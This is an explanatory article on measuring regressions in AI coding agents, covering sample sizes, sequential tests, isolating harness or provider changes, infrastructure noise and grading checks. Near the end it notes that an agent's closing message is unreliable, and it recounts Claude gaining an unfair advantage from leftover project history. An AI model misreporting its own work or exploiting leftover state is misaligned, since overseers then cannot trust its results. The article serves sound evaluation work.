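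The team can ask a narrower question, whether the agent now does worse on these 20 tasks. The first term then drops out, because both batches contain the same tasks. Suppose the ten easy tasks still always pass in November, while the pass rate on the other ten falls from 60% to 30%. The average falls from 80% to 65%, and about 80 runs in each batch, four per task, are enough to detect the drop.

If the team wants to draw conclusions about similar tasks that it hasn't tested, it also has to allow for the fall being larger on some tasks than others. Miller's formula for paired comparisons, in which every task appears in both batches, is:

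tasks needed = 7.85 × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / (p₁ − p₂)²

D is the variance of the change from task to task, W₁ and W₂ are the run-to-run variation before and after, and K is the number of runs per task in each batch. With D at 0.0225, W₁ at 0.12 and W₂ at 0.105, the team needs about 86 tasks with one run each or 24 tasks with five runs each. With one run per task, pairing reduces the 135 runs to 86. Five runs per task takes 120 runs per batch, but the team has far fewer tasks to write.

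Suppose the team runs each of its 20 tasks four times in September and four times in November, and the passes fall from 64 of 80 to 52 of 80. Fisher's exact test, which ignores which task each run belongs to, gives a p-value of about 0.05. The team can instead shuffle the labels "September" and "November" among the eight runs of each task many times, and count how often the gap is at least this wide. If the ten harder tasks are about equally hard, this gives a p-value of about 0.02. It is lower because this test removes the differences between tasks.

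When researchers have only one run per task, they often use McNemar's test, which checks whether the split between newly failed and newly passed tasks is too uneven to be chance. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses it but cautions that it doesn't measure how much another run would differ, so the researchers repeated part of their experiment. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, which is at least as large as many published improvements.

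### Why daily checks raise false alarms

If the team tests an unchanged agent every day at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Comparing every day with the same September baseline makes the tests partly dependent and lowers this figure, but it stays far above 5%.

When many tasks are tested at once, some can show a significant change by chance. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 104 banking tasks. The average success rate rose by 14.5 points, although the observed rate fell on 28 tasks. They counted 46 tasks with a significant change in either direction, but at the 5% level, about five would be expected by chance even if none of the 104 had changed.

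The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 30 daily tests, the level falls from 5% to 0.17%, and each batch needs about 270 runs instead of 135. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies Holm's method to every comparison in a set, including those a user might prefer to leave out. The method suits a batch of 20 tasks better than daily checks, because the team needs all the p-values before it can rank them.

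Sequential methods let the team look at the results after every run. One option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to be valid whenever the user stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies confidence sequences to benchmarks, so an evaluator can stop paying for answers once the estimate is precise enough. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals for the same number of runs.

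Another option, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, is the sequential probability ratio test. The team keeps a running ratio that starts at 1 and compares how well a success rate of 65% explains the results with how well 80% does:

1. After a pass, multiply the ratio by 0.65/0.80.
2. After a failure, multiply it by 0.35/0.20.
3. If it reaches 16, conclude that the rate has fallen. If it drops to 0.21, conclude that it hasn't. Otherwise, do another run.

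These limits give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The test takes about 25 runs on average if the agent is unchanged and 31 if its rate is 65%, whereas a fixed-size test against a known rate of 80% would take about 50. Bhardwaj's example shows larger savings when an agent has got worse, but its figures don't follow from the paper's formulas. The example gives an average of 34 runs for an agent whose rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, but the formula gives about 54.

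For monitoring with no planned end, the team can adapt the test by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it drops below 1 and raising an alarm when it reaches 55. If the rate is still 80%, false alarms come about 1,300 runs apart on average. A fall to 65% takes about 55 runs to detect. At ten runs a day, on tasks picked at random from the suite, the team would get a false alarm about every four months and detect the fall in less than a week. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real fall. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as this kind of trade-off.

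Both versions treat 80% as exact. If that figure came from 135 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 73% and 87%. False alarms would be much more frequent if the true rate were 75%. The team therefore needs a large baseline before it starts.

### Finding the layer that changed

A real fall since September could come from the harness, the provider or the team's own test environment. To separate these causes, the team can rerun the tasks with some layers held fixed.

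A team can install September's version of the harness beside the current one and run each task in both, in random order. The order matters because if all the old runs happened on Monday and all the new ones on Tuesday, a problem with the provider's servers on Tuesday could look like a fault in the new harness. The old version may still fetch current feature flags from its maker's server, so installing it doesn't always restore September's harness completely.

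A team can check whether its environment has changed by also testing a frozen open-weight model. The team has to run this model on its own hardware with unchanged serving software, since companies that host such models also change their setups. The model doesn't have to match the commercial one, but it has to pass some tasks and fail others, because a model that always fails can't get worse. If its success rate also falls in September's harness, the team should look for a cause outside the provider, such as a change to a website that the agent uses.

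To test the provider without the harness, the team can save a request from a September run with all its instructions, tool descriptions and file contents. They can then send it directly to the API 50 times in September and 50 times in November, and compare how often the model chooses each action. This costs little because each test needs only one reply. If the provider offers logprobs, tracking them can detect smaller changes.

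| Result | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Success falls only in the new harness | The harness update |
| Success falls in both harnesses; saved requests produce different actions; the frozen model is steady | The provider's model or backend |
| Success falls in both harnesses and with the frozen model | Tasks, tools, grading programs or test machines |
| Success falls in both harnesses; saved requests and the frozen model are steady | A provider fault that affects only other requests or long sessions, or a flag that reaches both harness versions |

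Each row depends on several comparisons, and each comparison needs enough runs. With 20 runs of the frozen model, a "steady" result may only mean that the team couldn't detect a drop. Two layers can also interact, for example when a new harness works well with every model except the one the team uses.

Logs narrow the search at almost no cost. For every run, the team should record:

- the model name in both the request and the response, the effort setting and the platform
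- the harness version, the system prompt if it is visible, the instruction file and the list of tools
- the time, and any compaction, refusal, fallback or timeout

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that to reproduce an agent's failure, testers have to control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run, and that current testing frameworks give them little help. Logs can't show changes that the provider doesn't disclose, and the team has to start logging before anything goes wrong.

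### Timeouts and machine resources

The computer that runs the agent's commands can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model and harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

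Fewer crashes explain only part of this gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but did not significantly change the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory made new approaches possible, such as installing a large set of data-analysis packages. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase raised the score by only 1.54 points.

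Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. This is probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, which can push a run past its time limit. The company recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days. It also recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops it, so that a brief peak in memory use doesn't end the run.

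Leaving out runs that crashed or timed out can hide a real decline. For example, if the new harness makes the agent start programs that use too much memory, the resulting crashes are part of the decline. The team should decide how to count such runs before it sees the results, and report the success rate both with and without them.

### Pinned versions and regression suites

Pinning a model snapshot and a harness version is the easiest safeguard, but the provider can still change its servers without changing the snapshot's name. The team also misses improvements and security fixes until it updates.

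A regression suite is a set of tasks that the agent already handles and that the team reruns after every change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks with a success rate close to 100%. Fewer runs are also needed to detect a decline on these tasks. Detecting a 15-point fall from 98% takes about 56 independent runs per batch, compared with 135 for the same fall from 80%. However, easy tasks may keep passing while the agent gets worse at harder ones.

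Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. That is reasonable for a new product, but with 50 tasks run once each per batch, a comparison can reliably detect only a drop of about 25 percentage points from an 80% success rate, or a somewhat smaller drop if the results are paired by task. Every run should start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude had an unfair advantage because it could read the project history left by earlier attempts.

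The team can check the test suite by breaking the agent on purpose. Bhardwaj proposes making small harmful changes to the prompt, tools, model or context and counting how many the suite detects. If the team removes a tool that the invoice repair needs and every test still passes, the suite is missing a test. For suites that use a model as judge, Kaplan found that most of the noise came from variation in the tested model, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

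Bhardwaj also proposes a way to test with fewer runs, by comparing patterns in behaviour such as the tools an agent uses and the structure of its output. In the paper's experiments, this method detected 86% of changes, while pass/fail tests detected none. Detecting a change this way doesn't show that results got worse.

### "Test Before You Deploy"

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, combine such tests into a procedure for model updates. It has three components:

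- **Production contracts** state what the application requires. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON (a format for structured data) every time and never violate a security rule.
- **Risk-category suites** test each kind of requirement separately, so that better database code can't hide a new formatting fault in an average.
- **Compatibility gates** compare the results with the contract. If any category falls short, the team doesn't adopt the update until it has revised the prompt or workflow, or switched to a fallback, and tested again.

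The evidence for the procedure is thin. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts and ran each three to five times, by hand, on seven Claude models through Anthropic's web interface. They chose their thresholds by intuition. Database and authentication functions were stable across models, while tasks with structured output varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. These examples support testing formatting separately, but they mostly come from comparing different models. Chishti and colleagues did not measure how many bad updates a gate stopped, or how many good ones it delayed, in actual use.

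They suspect a silent change in only one case, where a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. They suggest that Anthropic's infrastructure had changed, but ordinary variation between runs could easily produce the same result.

Three to five runs are also too few to enforce such contracts. A model that produces valid JSON 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. To show at the 5% level that a success rate exceeds 95%, a team needs 59 runs without a failure. No number of runs can prove that a model will never break a security rule. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to set reliable thresholds or how many runs are enough.

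Requiring a test to pass before an update works best when the team chooses when to update, as it does with a new snapshot. If the provider changes its servers behind an existing model name, the agent is already using the changed servers when the test runs. The team can then only switch to another model, change the workflow or stop the agent.

### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, the team sends a small, randomly chosen share of real jobs to the new configuration and leaves the rest on the old one. Suppose the share is 10%, and the new configuration succeeds on 65% of jobs while the old one succeeds on 80%. The team would need about 86 jobs on the new configuration and 770 on the old one to detect the difference. By then the new configuration would have caused about 13 extra failures, compared with nearly 130 if the team had moved all 856 jobs to it.

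This kind of test uses real work, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a suite. Anthropic calls these comparisons A/B tests and describes them as slow. They can take days or weeks, need enough traffic, and show little about why a result changed. They also can't detect a backend fault that affects both configurations equally, because both success rates fall together. Only a comparison with earlier results would show it.

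### Checking the final state

All these methods need a reliable way to decide whether a run succeeded. The team should check the final state of the files or database, because the agent's closing message is not reliable. Such checks are easy to run, but someone has to write and maintain one for each task. For jobs without a single correct result, a check can test a property that must always hold, such as whether an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines.

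These checks can also be wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test expected. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, the same model first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic's staff fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

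OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If 30% of a team's own tasks rejected every solution, the runs on those tasks would be wasted, and a 15-point fall on the other tasks would lower the overall score by only 10.5 points. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that an agent can pass it, and reading the transcripts of failed runs before trusting the score.
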